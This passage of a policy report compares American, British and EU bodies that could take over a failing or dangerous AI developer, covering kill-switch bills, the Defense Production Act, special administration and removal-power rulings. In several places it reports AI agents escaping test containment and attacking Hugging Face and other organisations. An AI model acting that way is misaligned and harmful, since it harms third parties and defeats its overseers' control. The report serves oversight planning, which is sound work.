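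The maximum fine would be $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) also reports. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $185 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so even the higher fine would take only about 11 per cent of its daily revenue. A company might decide to pay if it thought a shutdown would cost more. But the Secretary could ask the Attorney General to sue, and managers would find a court order harder to ignore.

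The triggers would not cover every danger. None of them mentions the theft of model weights, and the Secretary could not issue an emergency order until an incident had happened. The bill also excludes anything that occurs during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an OpenAI test. Homeland Security could argue that the agents left the test when they broke out of their isolated computers, but OpenAI could dispute this while the attack continued.

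A company that trained a powerful model but sold little would fall below the revenue threshold unless CISA changed the definition. Lieu has also acknowledged that the bill would not affect open-weight models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI kill switch bill*). Anyone can download and run these models, and the developer cannot switch off the copies.

Like any stop order, a shutdown under the bill would leave the developer's managers in charge. The Secretary could not replace them, borrow money to pay the engineers or sell the business. If the model served hospitals, the managers would decide what to offer the hospitals instead. CISA could require companies to prepare an older model or a backup system for such cases, but no public body would have to pay for either if the company ran out of money.

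The case for Homeland Security rests on CISA's experience with cyber incidents and on the bill's preparation duties. Regular checks that every large developer can stop its models would be very useful to whichever body became the AI authority. But in June 2026, after a year of workforce cuts, CISA was only preparing to expand hiring (DiMolfetta, 2026, *White House cyber office hire triggers leadership changes inside infrastructure security agency*). Its specialists defend networks, and few would know how to run a frontier model. The president can also fire the department's head at will, which gives the agency little independence from the White House.

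The bill also overlaps with the FRONTIER Act, which would reserve such emergency orders for the Commerce Secretary. The FRONTIER Act sets higher thresholds for harm but allows action before the harm occurs. After the break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed for the Act to include rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). If Congress passed both bills, it would need to decide which Secretary was in charge when a model met both tests.

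### The Defense Department and the Defense Production Act

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has cleared staff, secure sites and round-the-clock operations. It also includes the NSA, whose specialists could help find out whether a foreign government was copying a developer's weights. The department has no power to take over an American company, but in February 2026 it threatened to use a law that gives the government considerable control over what companies supply.

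The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models without the company's contractual bans on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until Friday to agree. If he did not, the Pentagon might invoke the Defense Production Act or declare the company a supply-chain risk, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). The legal-affairs site Lawfare reported that by Friday the administration had apparently dropped the Defense Production Act threat and chosen the supply-chain designation.

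The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that Title I lets the government move its own orders to the front of a company's queue, which agencies do regularly. Title I also lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for national defence and require companies to accept contracts. Presidents have made little use of the allocation power since the Korean War, so courts have had few chances to define its limits.

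The legal position depends on what the government demands. If the Pentagon asked for the existing model without the contractual restrictions, it could argue that it wanted the same product on different terms. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions are part of its product and that it sells no unrestricted version. By default, the regulations let a company refuse orders for things it does not supply. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government here.

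An order to retrain the model without its safeguards would be harder to defend, because the result would look much more like a new product. Courts are sceptical when officials claim sweeping powers from ambiguous laws. The company could also have a free-speech claim against forced retraining if judges decided that a company expresses its values through how it trains a model.

Neither demand amounts to taking over the company. The original Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. A year earlier, the Supreme Court had ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. A president who sent officials to seize a developer's weights under the Act would therefore face a serious legal challenge.

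The power to prioritise orders could still help an AI authority. If a failed developer needed chips or data-centre space to keep essential services running, the government could require suppliers to serve it first. The government would have to justify this as national defence, but recent presidents have interpreted that term broadly. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes uses ranging from the Covid response to clean energy and mineral production.

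An authority could not count on the Defense Production Act staying in force. Its powers lapsed in late 2025, and most were due to expire again on 30 September 2026 unless Congress extended them. The government was still directing money from the Act to energy projects that October, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). But that money might have come from earlier appropriations, so it does not establish that the government could still use the Act to compel companies.

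The Pentagon's main disadvantage as a resolution authority is its stake in the outcome. It buys AI models and has tried to change the terms of their use, so a takeover could give it what it failed to win in negotiations. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA*, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim objected to the February threat, arguing that Congress had passed the Defense Production Act to respond to emergencies and protect national security. Military control would also worry foreign customers, as well as users whose private conversations would pass to the department that contains the NSA.

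Rozenshtein observes that officials don't need to win in court if a credible threat changes a company's behaviour. This is a reason not to give the Pentagon any takeover power. The department could still lend staff with security clearances to an AI authority and help it investigate theft, as long as another body decided when a takeover was justified and controlled access to the models.

### The Energy Department's laboratories

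The Energy Department has 17 national laboratories, nearly all run by contractors. Three of these, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, design and maintain American nuclear weapons and have decades of experience guarding information that would be extremely dangerous in the wrong hands. Their staff include computer scientists with high-level security clearances, and their classified computers could hold sealed model weights.

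The department could therefore provide the secure site that CAISSI lacks, without waiting for a new building. Its laboratories also have far more computing power than the authority would need to test frontier models, though the authority would have to reserve some of it in advance because the machines already have other users.

The department's nuclear emergency teams are a useful model for surge staff. Many of their members have ordinary jobs at the laboratories, train together and respond to emergencies when the department calls them. An AI authority could organise engineers in the same way.

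The laboratories' experience is less useful for keeping a developer's business running. Their supercomputers serve researchers whose jobs can wait in a queue, while a developer must answer millions of customers at once. Laboratory staff also have little experience settling creditors' claims or selling a company.

The Energy Department also has no general power over AI companies. Its authority over nuclear weapons and secrets does not extend to a developer just because the developer's model is dangerous. The June executive order gives roles to the Treasury, Defense, Homeland Security and Commerce departments but does not name Energy. The Energy Secretary answers to the president, although the contractors give laboratory staff some distance from daily politics.

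### The FDIC

The FDIC lacks AI engineers but has most of the other skills a receiver needs. If a developer went bankrupt but its models were safe and its engineers kept working, the FDIC would probably know better than any other candidate how to keep the company together until a buyer appeared.

The FDIC also has steadier funding than the other agencies. Banks pay for its work, so the agency could keep operating during a lapse in annual appropriations. But Congress would have to pass a law letting it spend that money on an AI developer, and amend Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act, which excludes companies whose business is not mainly financial.

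New Consensus's proposed FDIC-Tech would be a division of the FDIC, so it would inherit experienced lawyers, contracts with valuers and a tested way of organising receiverships. It would still have to recruit all the staff needed to find hidden copies of a model, replace encryption keys or test an agent. Until then, it would depend on the developer's own staff and would struggle to tell whether they were hiding something.

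The FDIC might also be busy with bank failures when an AI developer fails. The same crash could hurt banks that had lent heavily to AI companies, and the agency had too few staff for the large bank failures of 2023. Congress would need to keep the FDIC from moving the AI division's staff to bank failures, or the division might lose its receivership experts when it needed them.

The FDIC is more independent than the cabinet departments because a board makes its main decisions. But the president appoints the board, and the staff cuts of 2025 showed how far an administration can shape the agency. Deciding that a solvent developer was dangerous would also be well outside the FDIC's expertise, so it would have to rely on another body's judgment about the model and would share the blame if that judgment proved wrong.

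### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, days after leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the group, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026). Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael.

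The group has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The deadline is 1 February 2027, counting from the announcement. By 8 November, the White House had told the Associated Press that Trump had formally established the group. The administration had not said how it would check whether companies were keeping to the September accord.

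The best argument for involving the Force is that it brings together officials whose departments would have to cooperate in a takeover. The vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries are also members. The members could agree in advance who would call whom, who would secure the weights and which department would lend engineers. They could use the report to recommend that Congress create a resolution authority.

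The Force would be a poor choice for the resolution authority. It is a temporary committee of senior officials, with no legal power over developers, no engineers of its own and no resolution fund. It has 120 days to write its report, and a takeover could last much longer. It reports directly to the president and the chief of staff, so it would do little to reassure a company that feared political retaliation. However, if a developer failed before Congress had passed a law, officials might well turn to the Force to coordinate the response.

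### The candidates against the five tests

Congress could provide the missing legal powers and money in one statute. Recruiting the technical staff would take longer, and a department that already has a stake in the models could not easily become independent. The table compares the candidates as they stood in early December 2026, before any such reform.

| Candidate | Legal power to take over a developer | Able to act within days | Technical staff | Money | Independence |
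|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | None | Could help with testing, but not run a takeover | Strong evaluators, but too few | About $10 million a year | Weak: no permanent leader, informal White House reporting |
| Commerce's export bureau | None; can restrict exports, though its reach over remote access is disputed | Yes, for a prohibition | Specialists in exports, not in running models | Annual appropriations, no resolution fund | Weak: part of a cabinet department |
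| Homeland Security, through CISA | None; the AI Kill Switch Act would add only emergency orders | Yes, for cyber incidents | Network defenders, after a year of staff cuts | Annual appropriations, no resolution fund | Weak: part of a cabinet department |
| Defense | None; the Defense Production Act can direct supplies when in force | Yes | Strong in cybersecurity, through the NSA | Large budget, but none for resolution | Very weak: a customer with its own interest in the models |
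| Energy | None | Probably, if the laboratories prepared teams | Strong in secure computing, little experience of commercial inference | Annual appropriations, no resolution fund | Limited: contractors provide some distance |
| FDIC | Only over banks and some financial companies | Yes, including at weekends | No AI engineers | Paid by banks, but cannot spend its funds on AI developers | Strongest of the seven, though still exposed to political pressure |
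| Super Intelligence Force | None | Could coordinate other bodies | None of its own | No resolution fund | Very weak: reports to the president and chief of staff |

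## British and European bodies that could take the role

Britain and the EU each have an experienced bank resolution authority and a separate public body that examines frontier AI models. Neither has a body that combines the two kinds of expertise, or a law written for taking over an AI developer. Britain has a procedure for keeping energy and water companies running after they fail, which is a closer precedent than anything in the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. In both places, the authorities would have jurisdiction over only part of each of the largest developers, because the parent companies are American.

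### UK AISI and the Cabinet Office

The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body for frontier models, has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million of funding a year and priority access to public computing programmes worth over £1.5 billion. The illustrative takeover team had only 46 permanent employees, so the institute could probably supply all the model evaluators a British authority needed. The institute would still have to recruit people who can run inference for millions of customers, since its staff mostly do research and testing.

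UK AISI can test models before release because developers agree to it. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that the institute is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that developers will show it new models, disclose incidents or act when the institute's safety assessment differs from their own. The committee lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of any power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.

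The government had earlier promised to give the institute a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. The promise was meant to strengthen the institute's voluntary work with developers, so keeping it would not have created a power to take them over. In November 2026 the MPs found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety.

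UK AISI has also had trouble containing AI agents. In *Artificial intelligence update*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament that the institute was among the organisations whose agents had gone beyond their operators' intentions that summer. The institute had deliberately given its test environment internet access. Narayan said that existing security practice and comprehensive monitoring would almost certainly have prevented all the reported incidents. The institute stopped the relevant work, published an investigation and began tightening its controls. It would need to finish tightening them before taking custody of a dangerous model.

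In July 2026 the government abolished the institute's parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The Cabinet Office supports the prime minister and coordinates the response to national emergencies. The move should help the institute's warnings reach the people who would have to act on them, but it puts its testers closer to politicians.

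So far the institute appears able to give unwelcome advice. Its directors warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. The next day Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs and promised to publish it, according to a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). CAISSI, by contrast, has stopped publishing its research. But no statute protects the British institute if a later prime minister prefers to keep its warnings private.

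The government is also building a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents. It has committed £115 million to this and a separate biosecurity programme, though Narayan did not say how it would divide the money. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) explains that a major such incident could develop faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments usually plan for. UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre, which helps organisations defend their computer systems, are working out how to respond. Their specialists could serve as surge staff for a takeover team, but they would need training in running a developer's systems as well as in defending other people's.

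### The Bank of England

The Bank of England sold Silicon Valley Bank's British subsidiary over a weekend, and its statutory independence gives it more protection from ministers than a department has. However, its resolution powers cover only banks and certain other financial firms, and its small resolution team has no experience of securing model weights.

The Bank of England may acquire a supervisory role over some AI developers. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, the Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system. The Bank and the other financial regulators can then demand information from the company, set resilience rules for it and give it directions. If many British banks relied on one developer's models, the Treasury could designate that developer, and the Bank could then check its preparations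 for failure. Designation would not allow the Bank to replace the developer's managers or take possession of its weights.

Giving the Bank the whole job would also expose it to political disputes over AI. A mistaken finding that a developer was dangerous could damage public trust in the Bank, which also sets interest rates. The Bank could help at less risk by training another body's staff, lending it people who have handled a bank failure and joining its rehearsals.

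### Ministers' powers over company purchases

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 gives ministers strong powers over a company, but only when someone is acquiring control of it or of an important asset. Anyone buying more than 25 per cent of a company in one of 17 sensitive fields, including AI, must notify the government and wait for approval. Ministers have 30 working days to decide whether to begin a full examination of the purchase. That examination takes another 30 working days, which they can extend by 45.

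Ministers can block a purchase, attach conditions or order the buyer to sell. They can also appoint someone to run or supervise the company's activities, which is the part of the Act closest to resolution. After a final order, they can provide financial help. They have up to five years to act on a purchase that nobody reported. The Act also covers valuable information, such as source code and trade secrets, so it could probably apply to a sale of model weights.

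Penketh's *All change in government departments for the tech sector* reports that the Investment Security Unit, which administers the Act, moved to the business department in July 2026. The unit could help an AI authority reject unsuitable buyers. But ministers could not use the Act merely because a developer had lost control of a model or could no longer pay its staff, if the developer's ownership had not changed.

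Ministers' orders can also take a long time to carry out. In November 2022 ministers ordered the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia to sell at least 86 per cent of Newport Wafer Fab, a Welsh factory it had taken over the previous year. The sale was completed in March 2024, about 16 months later. Such a delay would matter more with an AI developer, because a buyer could copy a model's weights on the first day. Ministers would have to use an interim order to stop the transfer while they examined the deal.

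### Emergency regulations

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives ministers a much broader power. In an emergency that threatens serious harm in Britain, they can make temporary regulations that do almost anything an Act of Parliament could do, including requisitioning property. They must show that the need is urgent and that existing law may not be enough. The regulations lapse after 30 days, or after seven if both Houses of Parliament have not approved them, but ministers can make new ones.

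This is probably the nearest thing Britain has to a legal power to seize a dangerous developer's local operations. Officials would have to draft the regulations, choose a team and settle who pays during the emergency itself, and courts could review their actions. Governments have been reluctant to use the power, and did not use it even during the Covid pandemic. It would also be poorly suited to an ordinary insolvency, which might threaten important services without endangering anyone.

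Parliament can also create new powers quickly. On Saturday 12 April 2025 it returned from its Easter break and passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act in a day, because ministers feared that the Chinese owner of British Steel would let the Scunthorpe blast furnaces go cold. The Act let ministers direct the company to keep the furnaces running, and take control of its assets if it refused, without taking ownership, so temporary control need not mean nationalisation. Emergency legislation may work less well for an AI developer, because ministers had some warning about the furnaces and could see them, whereas an AI model could be copied while Parliament debated.

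### How special administration works

An ordinary administrator tries to rescue an insolvent company or get the best result for its creditors. In a special administration, the administrator's main duty is to keep an essential service running until the company recovers or someone else takes over the service. British law has special administration regimes for energy suppliers, energy networks, water companies and several other industries.

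For an energy supplier, the process usually goes as follows:

1. The energy secretary, or the regulator Ofgem with the secretary's consent, applies to the High Court.
2. The court can appoint an administrator if the company cannot pay its debts or probably will not be able to. It can also do so if winding up the company would be justified in the public interest.
3. The administrator takes over from the directors and keeps supplying customers at the lowest reasonable cost. Creditors cannot seize the company's assets in the meantime.
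4. The government can lend the company money or guarantee its debts if its income does not cover the cost.
5. The administrator rescues the company or transfers its business to another supplier. The government can recover any remaining loss through charges on the industry, which customers ultimately pay in their bills.

A court can put even a solvent water company into special administration if the company has broken its main legal duties, or an enforcement order, so seriously that it should not keep its licence. This ground would be especially useful for AI because, like the conduct grounds in American banking law, it is a precedent for taking over a solvent developer. Parliament would first have to set safety rules for developers.

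### Bulb

Bulb was one of Britain's largest energy suppliers, with about 1.6 million customers. In 2021 wholesale gas prices rose sharply, while a government price cap limited what suppliers could charge households. Dozens of suppliers failed, and Ofgem transferred most of their customers to competitors. Bulb had too many customers for that to be practical, so the government put it into special administration, the first time it had used that regime for an energy supplier.

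| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22 November 2021 | Bulb announced that it would enter special administration |
| 24 November 2021 | The High Court appointed administrators from the advisory firm Teneo, and the government made up to £1.69 billion available |
| 29 October 2022 | The government announced a sale to the supplier Octopus Energy |
| November 2022 | The Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, put the cost at £6.5 billion |
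| 20 December 2022 | Bulb's customers transferred to Octopus |
| March 2023 | The National Audit Office put the support at about £3 billion and the expected loss at about £250 million |

Customers kept their supply throughout, and their credit balances were safe. The administration lasted almost 13 months, during which the government bore the risk of changing energy prices. Suppliers normally protect themselves by buying energy far in advance, but the government decided not to do this for Bulb. The estimated cost fell when wholesale prices fell. Octopus also agreed to repay most of the support, and by 2024 it said that it had.

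Three competitors challenged the sale, arguing that the government had not offered them the public support it gave Octopus. The High Court rejected their case in March 2023, after the customers had moved. An AI authority could reduce the risk of such a dispute by telling every approved bidder at the start what support was available.

### Would special administration suit an AI developer?

Special administration would suit an insolvent but safe developer fairly well. It would give the administrator a legal duty to keep inference running for essential customers, which neither Chapter 11 nor ordinary British administration does. A court would appoint the administrator, so ministers could not seize a company simply by announcing it. The regime also needs no permanent staff of administrators, since insolvency firms can supply them.

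But Bulb was much simpler to run than an AI developer. It bought energy and sent out bills, while separate network companies delivered gas and electricity to people's homes, so supply would have continued even if Bulb's computers had failed. An AI developer's computers produce the service itself, so the court would need to appoint engineers alongside the insolvency specialists.

Keeping a developer going would also cost more. Even if the government had spent all £3 billion of Bulb's support during the 13 months of administration, it would have spent about £230 million a month. In the earlier illustration, Anthropic needed about ten times as much after losing half its revenue. Bulb's customers still needed energy and had few cheaper suppliers to switch to during the crisis. A developer's customers could leave within days, and 13 months would be long enough for its models to become obsolete.

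The largest gap is preparation. The administrators arrive when the company fails, and nobody in their position has checked in the years before where its essential records are or who can operate its systems. That may be tolerable for a company whose business resembles its competitors', but a standing body would have to inspect frontier developers beforehand and keep a technical team ready for the administrator.

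The duty to maintain service would also need an exception for when a developer was dangerous. Otherwise, a court order telling the administrator to keep supplying customers might prevent the shutdown the takeover was meant to achieve. UK AISI could advise the court on what was safe to restart. Parliament would also need to decide which companies to cover, because AI developers, unlike energy and water companies, do not need a licence to operate.

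### The Commission's AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models. OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026) dates the office's creation to a Commission decision of January 2024. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against these developers through the office. It can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and require corrective measures, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU.

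The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* explains that the duties on the most advanced models cover loss of control, offensive hacking and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear incidents. These are the kinds of danger that might justify a takeover. Unlike UK AISI, which has to ask for access to a model, the AI Office can insist on it. This power would help the office prepare for a takeover by another body, or certify that one was needed.

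None of these powers amounts to taking over a company. An order to withdraw a model, like the proposed American stop orders, would leave the developer's managers in charge, and the developer could still run the model outside the EU or use it for its own research. The Act does not let the Commission appoint a receiver, pay the developer's electricity bill or arrange a sale. It also has no rules for a developer that is safe but insolvent.

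Fines are a limited threat as well. The maximum for these developers is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Three per cent is about 11 days' revenue at a steady rate. Because the Act uses turnover from the previous financial year, the limit lags behind a fast-growing company's revenue. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose twelvefold in a year, so a fine based on the year before would cost it only a day or two of current revenue if its earlier quarters had been similarly small.

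The European Commission's AI Office employed 140 people before its new powers took effect, 40 of them on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the Commission has since been adding staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. That is four times the office's earlier safety staff, and the figure does not include people to run a failed company.

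Recruiting them would be difficult at the salaries on offer. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found job postings paying between $55,000 and $120,000, with low taxes, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than $1 million.

The AI Office is part of the Commission, so the Meroni doctrine's limits on delegating discretion to separate bodies would be less of an obstacle for it than for a new EU agency. But being part of the Commission gives it little independence, since the commissioners who promote Europe's AI industry also control the office that supervises it. National authorities would probably have to carry out the takeover in any case, as they do for the Single Resolution Board.

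### The planned investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI

The Commission's first large test of its new powers concerns the agents that escaped in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude model reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. In October the Commission asked both companies for details, including whether any victims were based in the EU.

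Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that they had not opened by 6 December. A spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

The Act may not cover the incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers were already disputing the Act's reach in October. Bloomberg's sources thought the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission may have a stronger argument about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack and was already on public sale, than about the unreleased model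 that did most of the damage.

Nearly five months after the Hugging Face break-in, the Commission was still deciding whether to investigate. That pace may be reasonable for a fine, which a company can contest for years, but a resolution authority would have to decide within a day or two whether to act. If the research exemption does cover these tests, the EU would also need to change the AI Act before any authority could use it to deal with a dangerous model that hasn't been released.

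### How the candidates compare

The table shows each candidate as it stood in early December 2026. The special administrator is an existing kind of appointment that Parliament would have to extend to AI developers.

| Candidate | Legal power to take over a developer | Able to act within days | Technical staff | Money | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | None; developers grant access voluntarily | Could advise, but not give orders | More than 100, mostly in research and testing | £66 million a year, no resolution fund | Limited: part of the Cabinet Office |
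| Cabinet Office | None designed for this; ministers could make emergency regulations | Yes, for coordination | Through UK AISI | Public funds, but none set aside for resolution | Weak: serves the prime minister |
| Bank of England | Only over banks and certain financial firms | Yes, including at weekends | No specialists in running frontier models | Financial firms' levy and resolution funds, which do not cover AI developers | Strongest of the six |
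| Business department, under the investment Act | Only in connection with a purchase | Yes, for an interim order | Specialists in screening deals | Can fund a company after a final order | Weak: a minister decides |
| Special administrator | None over AI developers yet | Yes, if a team was ready | Would have to borrow engineers | Government loans, if Parliament provided for them | Strong: appointed by a court |
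| AI Office | None; can restrict or withdraw a model | Not shown so far | 140 staff, including 40 on AI safety | Commission budget, no resolution fund | Limited: part of the Commission |

### The limits of reaching an American company

A new statute could give any of these bodies power over a developer's local subsidiary, but not over its American parent. The MPs' committee notes that companies based in the United States and China, outside Britain's legal reach, develop most of the leading models. An authority in London or Brussels could take control of local subsidiaries, question their employees and secure the data centres on its territory, but it could not replace the parent's board in San Francisco or seize weights stored in Texas.

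A British or European authority could reach more of some frontier AI developers than others. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a British authority could reach many of the researchers behind Google's models, though the parent company, Alphabet, is American. France's Mistral is based in the EU, and an EU authority could take over the whole company. European offices and rented computers are a much smaller part of Anthropic's and OpenAI's businesses.

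The Bank of England dealt with Silicon Valley Bank's British subsidiary separately from its American parent, but the subsidiary had its own customers, deposits and capital. An American AI developer's subsidiary may have customers but depend on the parent for its models, updates and administrator accounts. A British or European authority might find a working copy of the model in a local data centre and block access from abroad so that the parent could not delete it. Hospitals could then keep using the model for a while. But the authority would have to repair faults without the people who built it, and might breach American export rules if the US government had ordered the model offline.

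When the American export order of June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide, no British or European body could have ordered the company to restore them. A British or European authority would therefore need an agreement with its American counterpart on how much warning it would get, which customers would keep their service and who would secure copies of the models held abroad. The United States does not yet have an AI resolution authority that could make such an agreement.

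## One body, several bodies or a new agency

No public body in the United States, Britain or the EU has both the legal power and the engineers to take over an AI developer. A legislature could enlarge one existing body, pair two, license private administrators or create a new agency. It would also have to decide how closely to tie the takeover team to the officials who supervise developers. Lawmakers have made different choices about this for banks.

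### Supervisors that also close banks

In the euro area, the ECB supervises the largest banks and a separate body, the SRB, resolves them if they fail. The two share information under a written agreement. The Bank of England and the FDIC each handle both supervision and resolution, and the FDIC is the main federal supervisor of most state-chartered banks.

A supervisor that also resolves failing firms has a reason to put off a takeover, because closing a firm draws attention to whatever its examiners missed. That incentive contributed to the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. The Federal Home Loan Bank Board supervised savings and loan associations, which took deposits and made home loans. It also ran their insurance fund and promoted the industry. The Board let hundreds of insolvent associations stay open, partly because the fund lacked the money to close them, and their losses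 grew. The clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion, and Congress abolished the Board in 1989.

Congress then limited how long regulators could wait. Since 1991, they have generally had 90 days to take over a bank once its shareholders' stake, excluding items such as goodwill, falls to 2 per cent of its assets. An AI law could set a similar deadline. For example, if a developer could not account for every copy of its weights within 24 hours, the supervisor would have to refer the case to the resolution authority. But a deadline helps only if the right warning sign triggers it. SVB, Signature and First Republic all failed while their reported capital was well above 2 per cent.

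The argument for combining supervision and resolution is that a supervisor already knows the firm's managers, systems and weak points. In 2023, that knowledge helped the FDIC less than one might expect. The FDIC supervised Signature and First Republic but not SVB, yet had at most three more days to prepare for their failures than for SVB's. Its own review concluded that it could have acted sooner and more forcefully at Signature.

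Both the benefit and the conflict would probably be greater with an AI developer. Banks keep their loan records in fairly standard forms, but outsiders could not learn a developer's software and administrator accounts in a weekend. However, a body that had tested a model and found no serious danger might have to admit within hours that it had been wrong.

Some institutions try to get the benefit without the conflict by separating the two jobs internally. EU law lets a national supervisor act as resolution authority only if the resolution staff have their own reporting lines. At the Bank of England, different deputy governors lead supervision and resolution, although both answer to the governor, who also chairs the main supervisory committee. But this separation can stop information from reaching the people who need it, as happened with SVB's resolution plan at the FDIC.

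### What protects independence

A levy on industry frees an authority from annual budget votes but not from political control, as the FDIC's staff cuts showed. Most bank authorities also rely on fixed terms for their leaders. The governor of the Bank of England serves a single eight-year term and so cannot seek reappointment. The SRB's chair and other full-time members serve five-year terms, and the EU's governments can dismiss them only for serious misconduct or if they can no longer do the job.

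Auditors and inspectors general help in a different way, by recording an authority's mistakes or political interference and publishing what they find. The FDIC's inspector general did this after the 2023 bank failures. But inspectors general can lose their jobs too. President Trump dismissed about 17 across the government in January 2025, and a federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

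Courts do more to protect owners and creditors from a resolution authority than to protect the authority from politicians. In the United States, however, judges have become one of the few checks a president cannot remove on a takeover.

### What Trump v. Slaughter changed

On 29 June 2026, in Trump v. Slaughter, the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without giving a reason. The decision overruled Humphrey's Executor v. United States (1935), which had let Congress protect them from such dismissals. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, and that an agency uses that power whenever it carries out a law against private parties, for example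 by issuing binding rules or suing them.

The Court did not rule on the FDIC, but the same reasoning very probably applies to it, because it issues binding rules, penalises banks and takes them over.

The FDIC's directors had little protection even before the ruling. The president appoints three of the five for six-year terms, but their statute, unlike the FTC's, does not limit the reasons for dismissing them. They could once have argued that judges should infer a limit, as the Supreme Court did for a war-claims commission in 1958, but that argument now has little chance. The other two seats go to the Comptroller of the Currency and the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, whom the president could already remove. The president could therefore remove a director the same day for voting against a takeover that the president wanted.

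The Federal Reserve is the exception. In Trump v. Cook, decided the same day, the Court cited the Fed's distinct history in upholding the law that lets a president remove its governors only for cause. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) calls the ruling narrow because it rested on the administration's failure to let the governor argue her case.

Together, the two rulings weaken Title II's system of approvals. The Fed's board, the FDIC's board and the Treasury Secretary must all support a takeover, but only the Fed's governors can now refuse without risking dismissal. An AI law that required three cabinet secretaries to agree would be an even weaker check, since the president could replace all three.

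Congress still has some ways to make an agency harder to control. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum or a supermajority vote, which could give members of the other party a veto. It warns, however, that such rules might leave an agency slow or unable to act. The rules also weaken when seats are empty. For most of 2025 the FDIC's board had only three members, all Republicans, so two votes were enough for a two-thirds majority. An AI law could let one official freeze a developer's systems for a few hours and require a supermajority only for a full takeover.

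Congress might also consider placing the AI authority inside the Federal Reserve to give it the same protection, but that would risk the Fed's own exemption. The dissenting justices in Slaughter asked how closely the Fed must resemble its historical predecessors to keep that exemption, and those predecessors did nothing like running AI developers.

### Four designs on a Friday night

In a hypothetical case, a cloud company warns the government at 6 p.m. on a Friday that files the size of a frontier model's weights are leaving a developer's network. The developer is solvent. Its managers deny a theft and refuse to disconnect their research computers. Several hospitals use a model that runs in the same cloud account. Congress has already passed a law allowing an immediate freeze and a takeover, provided a judge confirms them within 24 hours.

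| Task | One enlarged body | Receiver paired with a technical body | Licensed private administrator | New agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the transfers, by 8 p.m. | Its duty director | The technical body's duty director | The supervisor, because no administrator is in post yet | Its duty director |
| Take over accounts, starting by midnight | Its engineers | The technical body's engineers | The administrator's engineers, once a judge appoints them | Its engineers |
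| Keep the hospitals' service running, over the weekend | Its engineers, directing the developer's | The technical body, with the receiver handling contracts | The administrator | Its engineers, directing the developer's |
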